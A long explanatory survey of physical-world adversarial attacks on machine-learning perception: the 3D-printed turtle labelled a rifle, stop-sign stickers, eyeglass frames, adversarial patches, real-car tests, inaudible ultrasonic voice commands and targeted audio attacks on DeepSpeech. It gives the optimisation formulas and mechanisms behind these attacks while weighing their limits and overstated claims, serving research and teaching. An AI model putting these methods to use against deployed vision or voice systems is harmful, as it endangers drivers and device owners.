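An adversarial picture optimised for several fixed views can fail at the views in between. In the first version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues tried to make a picture of a tabby cat that would be labelled "oil filter" at any enlargement from 1 to 5 times. Ordinary projected gradient descent produced a picture that worked only at its original size. Optimising for enlargements of exactly 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times produced one that worked at those sizes but failed between them. They succeeded by optimising over enlargements drawn at random from the whole range.

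They named it expectation over transformation. "Expectation" is the statistician's word for an average over random draws, and a "transformation" is anything that happens to the input before the classifier receives it. If v stands for one such transformation, or view, the attacker's problem becomes:

> maximise Eᵥ[ log P(t | v(x′)) ] over all x′ such that Eᵥ[ d(v(x), v(x′)) ] ≤ ε

As in the ordinary problem, x is the original, x′ is the altered version and t is the label the attacker wants. Eᵥ means the average over views drawn from a range the attacker has chosen. Unlike in the ordinary problem, the score is averaged over these views, and the distance compares the two objects as they appear in each view, so a change to a part that is rarely visible adds little to the distance.

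The attacker can't compute an average over infinitely many views, but can estimate it. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a small random batch of views gives a rough but fair estimate of the right direction. The attack on the turtle repeats this cycle:

1. Draw a batch of random views, each with its own pose, camera distance, background, lighting and noise.
2. Render the turtle with its current colouring in each of these views.
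3. Run the rendered pictures through the classifier and average the logarithms of their "rifle" scores.
4. Backpropagate from that average to the colouring, and change the colouring slightly in the direction that raises it.

The next cycle uses new views. If the attacker reused the first batch, the turtle would fool the classifier from those views but fail from the ones in between, like the cat image that worked at five sizes but failed at sizes between them.

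The logarithm matters more here than it did with a single view. Suppose the "rifle" score is 90% in one pose and 1% in another. Raising the first to 99% or the second to 10% would add nine percentage points, so either change would raise the average score equally. But the first change raises the natural logarithm of the score by about 0.1, and the second raises it by about 2.3. Averaging logarithms therefore gives the most weight to poses where the attack is failing. The optimiser is still improving an average, though, so the attack may never work in some poses even when the average is good.

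### Why robustness needs a larger change

A turtle with two coloured spots shows how an attack weakens when it must work from more than one view. Suppose the gradient of the rifle score in pose A is (2, −1), so brightening the first spot by one unit raises the score by 2 and brightening the second lowers it by 1. In pose B the gradient is (−1, 2), so the two effects are swapped. The attacker may change each spot by at most one unit.

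For pose A alone, the best step is to brighten the first spot and darken the second, a change of (1, −1). This raises the score in pose A by 2 + 1 = 3 but changes the score in pose B by −1 − 2 = −3. The effect of a real attack on a single view may not reverse so exactly, but this is roughly why a slight turn or zoom can undo it.

The average of the two gradients is (0.5, 0.5), so the best step for the average is to brighten both spots, (1, 1). This raises the score by 2 − 1 = 1 in pose A and by −1 + 2 = 1 in pose B. The attack now works in both poses, but the gain in each is only a third of what the specialised step achieved in one. To gain 3 in each, the attacker would have to brighten both spots by three units instead of one, so working from more views requires a larger perturbation for the same gain.

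A third pose could make the attack impossible. If the gradient in pose C is (−1, −1), the three gradients add up to zero, so any step that raises the score in one pose must lower it in at least one other. A real texture has many thousands of coloured points, so an attacker has far more directions to choose from and is more likely to find one that works in every pose. The attack can still become impossible if the range of views is too wide. Athalye and colleagues give an extreme example: if a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, no perturbation can work.

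### From a flat texture to a solid turtle

In computer graphics, a solid object consists of a shape and a texture, which is a flat image that the software wraps around the shape. Athalye and colleagues changed only the turtle's texture, so x is the original texture and x′ the altered one. The attacker can choose the colour of every point on the surface but cannot directly set the pixels of the photograph.

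Gradient descent needs to know how a change in the texture affects the picture that the classifier receives. For a fixed pose this turns out to be simple. Each pixel of the rendered picture shows either the background or a particular spot on the turtle, whose colour is a weighted mixture of nearby texture pixels. Rendering is therefore a matrix product plus a constant:

> rendered picture = Mx + b

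The matrix M has one row for each pixel of the picture and one column for each pixel of the texture. It records where each part of the texture appears in the picture, and b adds the background.

Suppose the texture has four pixels and the picture has three. The first picture pixel shows a point halfway between texture pixels 1 and 2, the second shows texture pixel 3, and the third shows a background of brightness 0.8. Then the rows of M are (½, ½, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), and b is (0, 0, 0.8). Texture pixel 4 is on the far side of the turtle, so its column of M contains only zeros.

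The same matrix converts the gradient for the picture into a gradient for the texture. If the rifle score has slopes of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 with respect to the three picture pixels, its slopes with respect to the four texture pixels are 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0. The slope of 0.3 drops out because it belongs to the background, which the attacker can't repaint. The last slope is zero because texture pixel 4 is out of sight. In another pose M is different, and that pixel may come into view. Most entries of M are zero in any pose, so the calculation takes little compute.

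The researchers wanted the altered turtle to look as much as possible like the original. Rather than set a fixed budget, they added a penalty for visible colour differences:

> minimise Eᵥ[ −log P(t | v(x′)) + λ · ‖LAB(v(x)) − LAB(v(x′))‖² ]

LAB represents colours as numbers so that equal distances look about equally large to a person, which isn't true of ordinary red, green and blue values. The constant λ sets how heavily the formula penalises a visible change. A high λ keeps the turtle closer to the original but limits how far the optimiser can raise the rifle score. The formula has no upper limit on the change, so the colour distance is only a proxy for a person's judgement that the object is still a turtle.

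For the printed objects, the random views also had to include the changes that printing and photographing cause. Brightness is on a scale from 0 to 1, and distances are in the renderer's own units.

| What varied | Range |
|---|---|
| Orientation of the object | any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Sideways or vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background | plain colours, each channel from 0.1 to 1.0 |
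| Overall brightness, multiplied by | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Overall brightness, plus | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel separately, multiplied by | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Each colour channel separately, plus | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Random pixel noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 |

These ranges are so wide that multiplying the overall brightness alone could make a spot with brightness 0.4 reach the classifier at anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A perturbation that relied on exact values would be useless, so the optimiser has to find patterns that work across the ranges.

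The separate changes to each colour channel represent printing errors. Even a good colour 3D printer got the texture's colours noticeably wrong. Because the errors varied between prints, an attacker couldn't correct for them in advance, so the researchers treated them as one more random transformation. They thought a more accurate printer would have allowed a smaller perturbation.

Printing was also the main difficulty in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which revisited Kurakin's experiment with six flat pictures and a newer phone. Its method calculates the loss from the classifier's predictions on real photographs of the prints, so it doesn't need a mathematical model of the printer. In many cases this reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero, with budgets of 2 to 16 levels out of 255.

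### How often the attacks worked

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on flat pictures. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chose a wrong label at random for each, and optimised each photograph to receive that label under small rotations, shifts, noise, and changes of size and brightness. They then tested each altered photograph under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, Inception v3 gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time. Under the same transformations, it labelled the unaltered photographs correctly 70.0% of the time.

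Solid objects were harder, with an average success rate of 83.4% across 200 simulated objects, each combining a 3D model with a random target class and tested from 100 random views. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested 100 such objects and reported an average of 84.0%, the rates for single objects ranged from 0% to 100%. Results varied greatly with the choice of target, even for the same shape. When the target for a turtle was "jigsaw puzzle", that label scored 83% to 100% in the four views illustrated in the paper. When the target was "Bouvier des Flandres", a breed of dog, the scores were 1%, 6%, 21% and 84%.

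The researchers printed two of their objects, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso". They photographed each of them 100 times, walking around it and moving it up and down, and Inception v3 labelled the photographs as follows:

| Printed object | Attacker's chosen class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

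The classifier recognised ordinary prints of the turtle and the baseball every time, so the printing itself didn't cause the errors. If any wrong label had counted as a success, the success rate would have been 98% for the turtle and 90% for the baseball.

The other wrong labels were often related to the target. After "rifle", the most common label for the turtle was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". An alarm for any kind of firearm would therefore have gone off more than 82% of the time. The perturbation also seems to have given the turtle something that the network associates with guns in general, not just with the label "rifle".

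If the photographs were a random sample of possible views, 82 successes out of 100 would be consistent with a true rate between about 73% and 88%. They weren't quite random, because a person took them while walking around with a camera, and the researchers avoid calling them a random sample. Two objects are also too few to show how a typical printed object would do, and their results differed by 23 percentage points.

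### "Every viewpoint"

Most people heard a stronger version of the turtle result. labsix's own announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), said that Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle". MIT CSAIL, the researchers' laboratory, wrote "no matter what angle" in *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*. Boing Boing's *Google's AI thinks this turtle is a rifle* (2017) repeated labsix's wording, Digital Trends wrote "regardless of the angle", and Vice wrote "at any angle".

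It would be unfair to blame the journalists for this overstatement, because the earlier version of the paper also makes it. The caption of its first figure includes the phrase "at every viewpoint", but a table a few pages later gives success rates of 82% for the turtle and 59% for the baseball. The claim is badly wrong for the baseball, since the classifier failed to label about four in ten photographs of it as an espresso. The final version uses the more careful phrase "a variety of angles, viewpoints, and lighting conditions".

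The trade-site article *How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Fooled with 3D Printing…and Stickers* described the alterations as imperceptible to the human eye. Athalye and colleagues claim this for many of their examples but concede that others have noticeable perturbations. They require only that a person can still clearly identify the original object. Under Gilmer and colleagues' grades of what must stay the same, the altered object must preserve the original's content but need not be indistinguishable from it.

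Fortune (2017) described the target as Google's image-recognition software. Inception v3 did come from Google, but this was a white-box attack on a copy of that one classifier, not on an online service. The experiment didn't test whether the turtle would fool other classifiers. In some earlier experiments on photographs, transfer was much weaker than a white-box attack, so the 82% may not carry over.

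Athalye told Digital Trends that the group had chosen the two target classes at random and could have turned the objects into anything else. The random choice rules out the suspicion that the researchers picked a class that happens to resemble a turtle. The second claim is overstated, because in the simulations some pairs of object and target worked in every view and others hardly worked at all. A different random target might have worked much less well for the turtle.

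MIT CSAIL suggested that the method could produce a bomb that a network would classify as a tomato. On the same page, it cautioned that the group knew of no evidence that anyone was doing this, that 3D printing was slow and expensive, and that airport scanners use X-rays. X-rays are a serious obstacle because the attack changes only the surface colour.

The turtle was also optimised for a narrower range of views than "every viewpoint" suggests. The range included every orientation, but the largest camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. Lu and colleagues had based their objection mainly on distance, which they varied threefold. The cat labelled "oil filter" had dealt with that objection for flat pictures, with enlargements of up to five times. The turtle deals mainly with the objection about angle. Athalye and colleagues guarantee nothing outside the chosen range, although the turtle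 was still labelled a "rifle" in photographs taken in very different lighting.

All the turtle's published results are for a classifier from the mid-2010s. A search found no retest of the turtle or the baseball on recent models, so the published evidence doesn't show whether a current model would also label the turtle a rifle. The method has lasted, and other researchers soon used it to design printed patches that change the label of a whole scene. Athalye, with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, also used it to defeat defences that randomly transform each input before classifying it.

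One part of the objection remained unanswered after the turtle, because the turtle fooled a classifier, Inception v3, and the stop signs had been aimed at a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), written by the same group as the July paper, argued that this makes a great difference. A classifier receives a picture already cropped to the object. A detector has to place its own box and can't place it very accurately, so the pattern reaches the network with an unpredictable size and offset. In October 2017 the group saw no evidence that any pattern could still work despite this variation. By December the group had reported physical objects that fooled detectors, although the attacks needed large perturbations (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

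## Stickers on stop signs and other printed attacks

The turtle was printed with its altered colours, but a road sign is already standing, so an attacker has to add something to it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker who has a full copy of a car's sign classifier but can alter only the sign.

The stickers were designed to look like graffiti, which drivers often see and ignore. The change can be visible as long as the sign is still obviously a stop sign and doesn't arouse suspicion. This is a much looser requirement than a small perturbation budget.

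### Designing the stickers

The attack solves this problem:

> minimise λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, and M is a mask that equals 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and resizes the stickers to match the sign's position in that picture. J is the classifier's loss for the label t that the attacker wants, and E averages it over the pictures. The constant λ sets the penalty for large changes.

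The average works as it does in expectation over transformation, except that not all the pictures are simulated. Eykholt and colleagues thought simulation alone might miss subtle physical effects, so they photographed real signs at various distances and angles and in various light. They then added artificial changes in cropping, brightness and position.

NPS stands for non-printability score. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. If the printer can match the colour exactly, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero and the colour adds nothing to the score.

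The position of the stickers affected how well they worked. To find good positions, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign and penalised the total size of the changes. Ten changes of 1 then get the same penalty as a single change of 10. With the Euclidean distance, the ten small changes would get a penalty of only about 3.2, so the optimiser would tend to spread the change out. Penalising the total concentrated the perturbation in a few places. The researchers put the mask there and computed the stickers again using the Euclidean distance.

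### Stationary and drive-by tests

The researchers trained both of the classifiers they attacked. LISA-CNN, a network with three convolutional layers, recognises 17 kinds of American road sign and classified 91% of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, but replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop signs to experiment on. It classified 95.7% of its test images correctly.

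For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car, driving towards it from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen.

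| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Chosen label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign, subtly altered | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 | not reported |
| Black and white stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

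Both classifiers are small, and with only 15 positions, one photograph changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points. Some attacks also succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with abstract stickers 37% confidence for "Speed Limit 45" and 31% for "Stop". The lettering attack failed only at 10 feet or less, where a moving car would have little room to brake.

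The drive-by results undercut Lu and colleagues' argument that a car can rely on the majority of its frames. When the classifier gives about 85% of frames the same wrong label, a majority vote produces that label too.

The method also worked on Inception v3, the classifier that had labelled the turtle a rifle. When a microwave oven had one sticker on it, the classifier labelled it a "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs. It labelled a coffee mug with a sticker a "cash machine" in 10 of 14 photographs and mislabelled it in all 14.

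The researchers' biggest shortcut in the road-sign tests was to crop every picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the share of pictures given the attackers' chosen label fell to about 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. The stickers failed against the detectors tested in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, but Eykholt's group later extended the method to attack YOLO.

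### Eyeglass frames and patches

A year before the stop-sign attack, *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) confined an attack to printed eyeglass frames. The wearer can change only the colours of the frames to fool a face-recognition system. The frames can be visible as long as nobody in the room or watching the camera feed recognises them as an attack. If the system then fails to recognise the wearer, the wearer can blame the software.

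Sharif and colleagues call an untargeted attack dodging and a targeted one impersonation. Dodging can only be tested on a system that already recognises the attacker, so the researchers adapted an existing network to recognise themselves along with other people, 10 in one version and 143 in another. Three of the researchers wore the frames, and each dodged recognition at least 80% of the time.

Success at impersonation varied far more. One researcher passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. The conditions were easier than those for a road sign because the pose, distance and lighting hardly varied, as Eykholt and colleagues point out. Each pair of frames suited only one wearer's face. The group that made the frames later reported more robust and less conspicuous ones in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples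 with Objectives* (2019).

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up concealment and in return no longer needed to know the scene. Their attacker covers part of a picture with a patch that can have any colours at all:

> maximise E[ log P(t | A(p, x, l, v)) ]

The operation A rotates and resizes the patch p by a random amount v, then pastes it into the picture x at location l. The average is over random pictures, locations, rotations and sizes, so the optimiser has to find a patch that works against almost any background. One person can compute the patch, and anyone else can download and print it.

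In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers laid a printed patch beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also optimised a patch on four ImageNet classifiers and tested it on a fifth, pasting it at random places into 400 photographs for each patch size. The patch was far more effective than a picture of a real toaster. The attack transferred less well to a third-party phone app, which mislabelled scenes only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

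Brown and colleagues think the patch works because the classifier is trained to give each picture only one label. It therefore has to pick the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object. They expected a detector, which can report several objects, to label the patch a toaster and still detect the banana.

An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera. With this method, the attacker needs access to the camera but does not have to tamper with each object.

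### Tests on production cars

Car makers don't publish their sign-recognition models, so an attack on a production car usually has to rely on transfer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered signs that consistently fooled it in real driving. Such tests typically used one model of car.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say exactly which ones, but the four are among the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One of the cars recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed-limit signs, and one recognises both.

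The group chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the YOLO version of the stop-sign stickers. None had public code, so the group rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. They computed the stickers using two public detectors, then drove each car past the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, and the tests did not measure whether a car would brake.

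The group tested 30 combinations of three attacks, two public detectors and five pairings of a car with a type of sign, running each combination three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the two successful combinations used the descendant of the stop-sign stickers. Its original paper had reported a transfer rate of just 18.9%, so a production car can evidently be easier to fool than a laboratory model.

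Wang and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. A car like this needs to detect a sign only once, so a hiding attack has to work at every moment of the approach:

> chance of hiding the sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Each f is the attack's success rate during one interval long enough for the car to memorise the sign. If an attack hides a sign 80% of the time in each of five intervals, it hides the sign through all five 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The same memory makes a fake sign easier to plant, because the attack has to fool the car only once. With a 20% success rate in each of the five intervals, a fake sign would appear on the dashboard 67% of the time.

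In tests on public detectors, the attacks' success rates fell as conditions became more realistic. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the three attacks hid a stop sign in an average of 64% of frames. The average was 39% on six other detectors, and it fell to 12.6% after Wang and colleagues allowed for memory. On real cars, the attacks on stop signs worked in 2 of 12 combinations, or 17%, so the 12.6% estimate is at least plausible.

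Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that failed twice did remember them. The slow driving also helped the cars. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30, so it gets many more chances to detect the sign. By the group's formula, hiding attacks should succeed more often at normal speeds.

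Results from four cars in bright sunshine can't establish how vulnerable cars are in general. Researchers have continued to propose new attacks on signs, as in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which uses patches along a sign's edge.

### Whether attackers need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone would go to this trouble. A vandal can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in storms, and some junctions lack the signs they should have, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway.

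This objection only partly applies to the stop-sign stickers, because they are plainly visible and never depended on a small perturbation. Making them still takes far more skill than covering the sign with a bag. But they can look like graffiti, which drivers may ignore for months, whereas a fallen sign is conspicuous and somebody may soon put it back up. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help an attacker escape blame or keep an attack going for longer, but they deny that it is often essential. In 2018 they could find no convincing case of a real system whose attackers needed an undetectable change.

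Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that someone wearing the eyeglass frames to impersonate an employee at a guarded entrance would also have to fool the guard, and would do better with a good prosthetic mask. But this argument doesn't cover some of the situations Sharif and colleagues had in mind, such as unlocking a stolen laptop with no guard present, or avoiding recognition by a shop's cameras without attracting attention. Gilmer and colleagues do find a related case convincing, in which banned visitors try to get past cameras while guards watch for odd behaviour. Those visitors must look like ordinary people, but they don't have to stay close to any particular starting picture.

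The incidents documented in their paper support them. Spammers draw images from scratch to get past filters. Pirates have hidden films from YouTube's copyright checks inside 360-degree videos. Users of an app that detects hot dogs fooled it with ordinary objects and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The paper also includes a photograph of a stop sign that had been knocked over. None of these people needed a small perturbation, and most of them probably knew nothing about gradients. The record is biased, however, because an attack designed to look like a software error is less likely to be documented.

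The usual reply is that a worst-case test reveals a fault whether or not anyone exploits it. Gilmer and colleagues agree that errors found by optimisation "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible", but they object to calling their removal a gain in security. To show why, they tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened, which nobody had yet broken within its perturbation limit, by drawing a line across each digit in a random direction. Half the time, they needed six tries or fewer to cause a mistake.

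Hardening a model against small perturbations often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a car meets far more ordinary signs than altered ones. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with his colleagues about how to weigh this loss of accuracy against the protection. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error in most undefended models, however rare such errors are among all possible images. He proposed choosing a model based on how often it is likely to face an attacker. In one comparison he cites, a hardened model was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

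## Speech transcribed as a sentence nobody said

A voice assistant acts on any speech its microphone picks up, so an attacker does not have to touch the device. The simplest attack is to play a spoken command near the victim's phone. The victim would hear the command and could cancel it, so researchers looked for sounds that a machine would recognize as a command but a person would not.

### Commands in noise and ultrasound

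Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, made commands that sound like noise. Most speech recognisers begin by cutting a recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reducing each frame to a few numbers that describe its dominant frequencies. The researchers computed these numbers for an ordinary spoken command and rebuilt a sound from them, which removed much of the detail that people rely on but the recogniser does not use. They then adjusted four settings to find a sound that the recogniser still transcribed correctly but that people, ideally, could not understand. This black-box attack needed only the recogniser's transcripts.

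The researchers played the commands from loudspeakers about three metres from two phones, with recorded background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. They also paid people online to transcribe the commands, offering a bonus for each correct answer and allowing unlimited replays.

| Command | Phones, normal version | Phones, hidden version | People, normal version | People, hidden version |
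|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked well for "OK Google" but not for "Call 911", which people understood far more often than the phones did, perhaps because all the listeners were Americans and knew the phrase. Each figure for the phones comes from only 40 trials. The phones stopped responding when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away. A white-box version of the attack produced commands that listeners could not understand.

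A burst of strange noise may still make the owner suspicious. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made commands that people cannot hear at all, by moving them above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. A phone's recogniser ignores such frequencies too, but the microphone in front of it has a flaw. Its output is not exactly proportional to the incoming sound s and also contains a small squared term:

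> output = A·s + B·s²

The attacker sends an ultrasonic tone of frequency f and varies its strength with the command m, so that s = (1 + m)·cos(2πft). Squaring this gives:

> s² = (½ + m + ½m²) · (1 + cos(4πft))

The phone's filter removes everything above the audible range, including all of A·s and the part of s² around 2f. This leaves B·(½ + m + ½m²), which is the command plus a constant and some distortion. For example, if the command is a 2 kHz tone and f is 25 kHz, the loudspeaker emits only 23, 25 and 27 kHz, but the microphone produces a 2 kHz tone from the differences between them.

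Zhang and colleagues tested seven recognition systems on 16 models of device, and each of their attacks worked on at least one system. They started a FaceTime call through Siri and changed the navigation in an Audi. In a parallel project, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports success rates of 100% on an Android phone at three metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at two metres. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), later researchers reached a range of 7.6 metres with an array of ultrasonic speakers.

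These are not adversarial examples in the narrower sense, because the attacker does not start from a recording that has a correct transcription. In the ultrasonic attack, the microphone delivers speech and the recogniser transcribes it correctly, so a more accurate recogniser would not prevent it.

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, started from ordinary recordings. They attacked a small network that sorts one-second clips into words such as "yes", "no", "left" and "right". Without access to the network's gradients, they used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. The program made many copies of a clip with different random noise, ran each copy through the network to get the target word's score, and combined the highest-scoring copies. It then added a little new noise to the results and repeated the cycle up to 500 times. The noise changed only the lowest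 8 of the 16 bits in each sample, so no sample changed by more than 1% of the largest value it can hold.

The network gave the target word for 87% of 4,500 pairs of a clip and a target word. When 23 people labelled the successful clips, they gave the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time. The study gives no figure for how well people recognised the unaltered clips, so the attack may not have caused all of the remaining errors.

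### Why a transcript is harder than a label

A network that chooses among a few words is a classifier, so attacking it is much like attacking an image classifier. A recogniser that transcribes whole sentences is harder to attack. In 2017 the best targeted attack, Houdini, could only produce transcriptions that sounded similar to the original phrase. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, set out to make a recogniser transcribe any recording as any sentence.

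The attack targeted Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, which divides each second of a recording into 50 frames. For each frame, it outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space and a blank, written ε. A separate decoding step turns these probabilities into text.

An attacker can target "rifle" in an image classifier by raising the score for that label, but DeepSpeech has no score for "open the door" because there are too many possible sentences to list. One second of sound allows 28⁵⁰ sequences of symbols, a 73-digit number. The attacker also has to decide when each letter should occur, and there are usually a great many ways to spread a sentence over the frames.

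The people who train recognisers face the same difficulty. They have recordings and transcripts but don't know which frame goes with which letter. They use a loss called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, which adds up the probabilities of all the possible timings. To turn a sequence of symbols into text, CTC merges any symbol that repeats without a break, then deletes the blanks, written ε. The sequence a a b ε ε b becomes a b ε b after merging and "abb" after the blank is deleted. Without a blank between them, the two b's would have merged into one, so a recogniser needs blanks to write double letters.

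A sequence that reduces to a given text is called an alignment of that text. The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, one from each frame, and the probability of the text is the sum over all its alignments:

> P(text) = sum over alignments of (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)
>
> loss = −log P(text)

Suppose a recogniser with only three symbols outputs these probabilities for three frames:

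| Frame | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five alignments reduce to "ab". Their probabilities are 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 for a a b, 0.126 for a b b, 0.036 for a b ε, 0.168 for a ε b, and 0.063 for ε a b. These add up to 0.519, so the loss is −log 0.519, or about 0.66. A real recording has too many alignments to list, but a standard method called dynamic programming computes the total frame by frame.

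Training lowers this loss for the sentence that the speaker said, and the attacker lowers it for a sentence that nobody said.

### From the loss back to the sound

The gradient also has to pass through the preprocessing. DeepSpeech's network receives only features computed from the sound wave. For each frame, a program measures the strength of each frequency with a Fourier transform and groups the frequencies into bands that are wider at higher frequencies, roughly as in human hearing. It then takes logarithms and keeps the components that hold most of the information. Alzantot and colleagues had used a genetic algorithm because they believed that nobody could efficiently compute a gradient through these steps.

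Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the audio samples. A Fourier transform is a weighted sum of the samples with fixed weights, so it is a matrix product like the one that rendered the turtle. The other steps also have derivatives, so backpropagation can run from the loss through the network and the features to each of the 16,000 samples in a second of sound. The earlier white-box attack with hidden commands built its sounds one frame at a time, whereas this one adjusts the whole recording at once.

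The attack solves this problem:

> minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ, t) such that dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

Here x is the recording and t is the attacker's sentence. As in the attacks on images, δ is the perturbation and c is the weighting constant. The attacker lowers the limit τ each time the optimiser finds a δ that works, and stops when the optimiser can no longer find one.

The limit is in decibels. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest value in the perturbation with the largest value in the recording:

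> dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀( peak of δ / peak of x )

A perturbation with the same peak amplitude as the recording is at 0 dB, and every 20 dB below that divides the amplitude by ten. A level of x dB means an amplitude ratio of 10^(x/20), so −31 dB is 10^(−31/20), or about 2.8% of the recording's peak.

### What DeepSpeech transcribed

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings in Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. An attack succeeded only if the output matched the chosen sentence exactly, without a single misspelling. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. They then tried several variations:

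| Attack | Mean distortion | Share of the original peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same with an improved loss, for one decoder only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music to a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The distortions behind the first row's figure varied widely, with 95% of them between −45 and −15 dB, or about 0.6% to 18% of the peak. The paper's abstract describes the altered recordings as "over 99.9% similar" without defining similarity. That percentage may refer to the sound's power, since the square of 2.8% is about 0.08%. Measuring by power makes any small change look smaller.

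Each extra character in the attacker's sentence required about 0.1 dB more distortion. Longer recordings were easier to alter, partly because removing speech takes much less distortion than creating it, as the last row of the table shows. An attacker with a long recording can therefore keep the sounds that fit the target sentence and silence the rest. The theoretical maximum is fifty characters per second of audio, one for every frame, which is several times faster than anybody talks.

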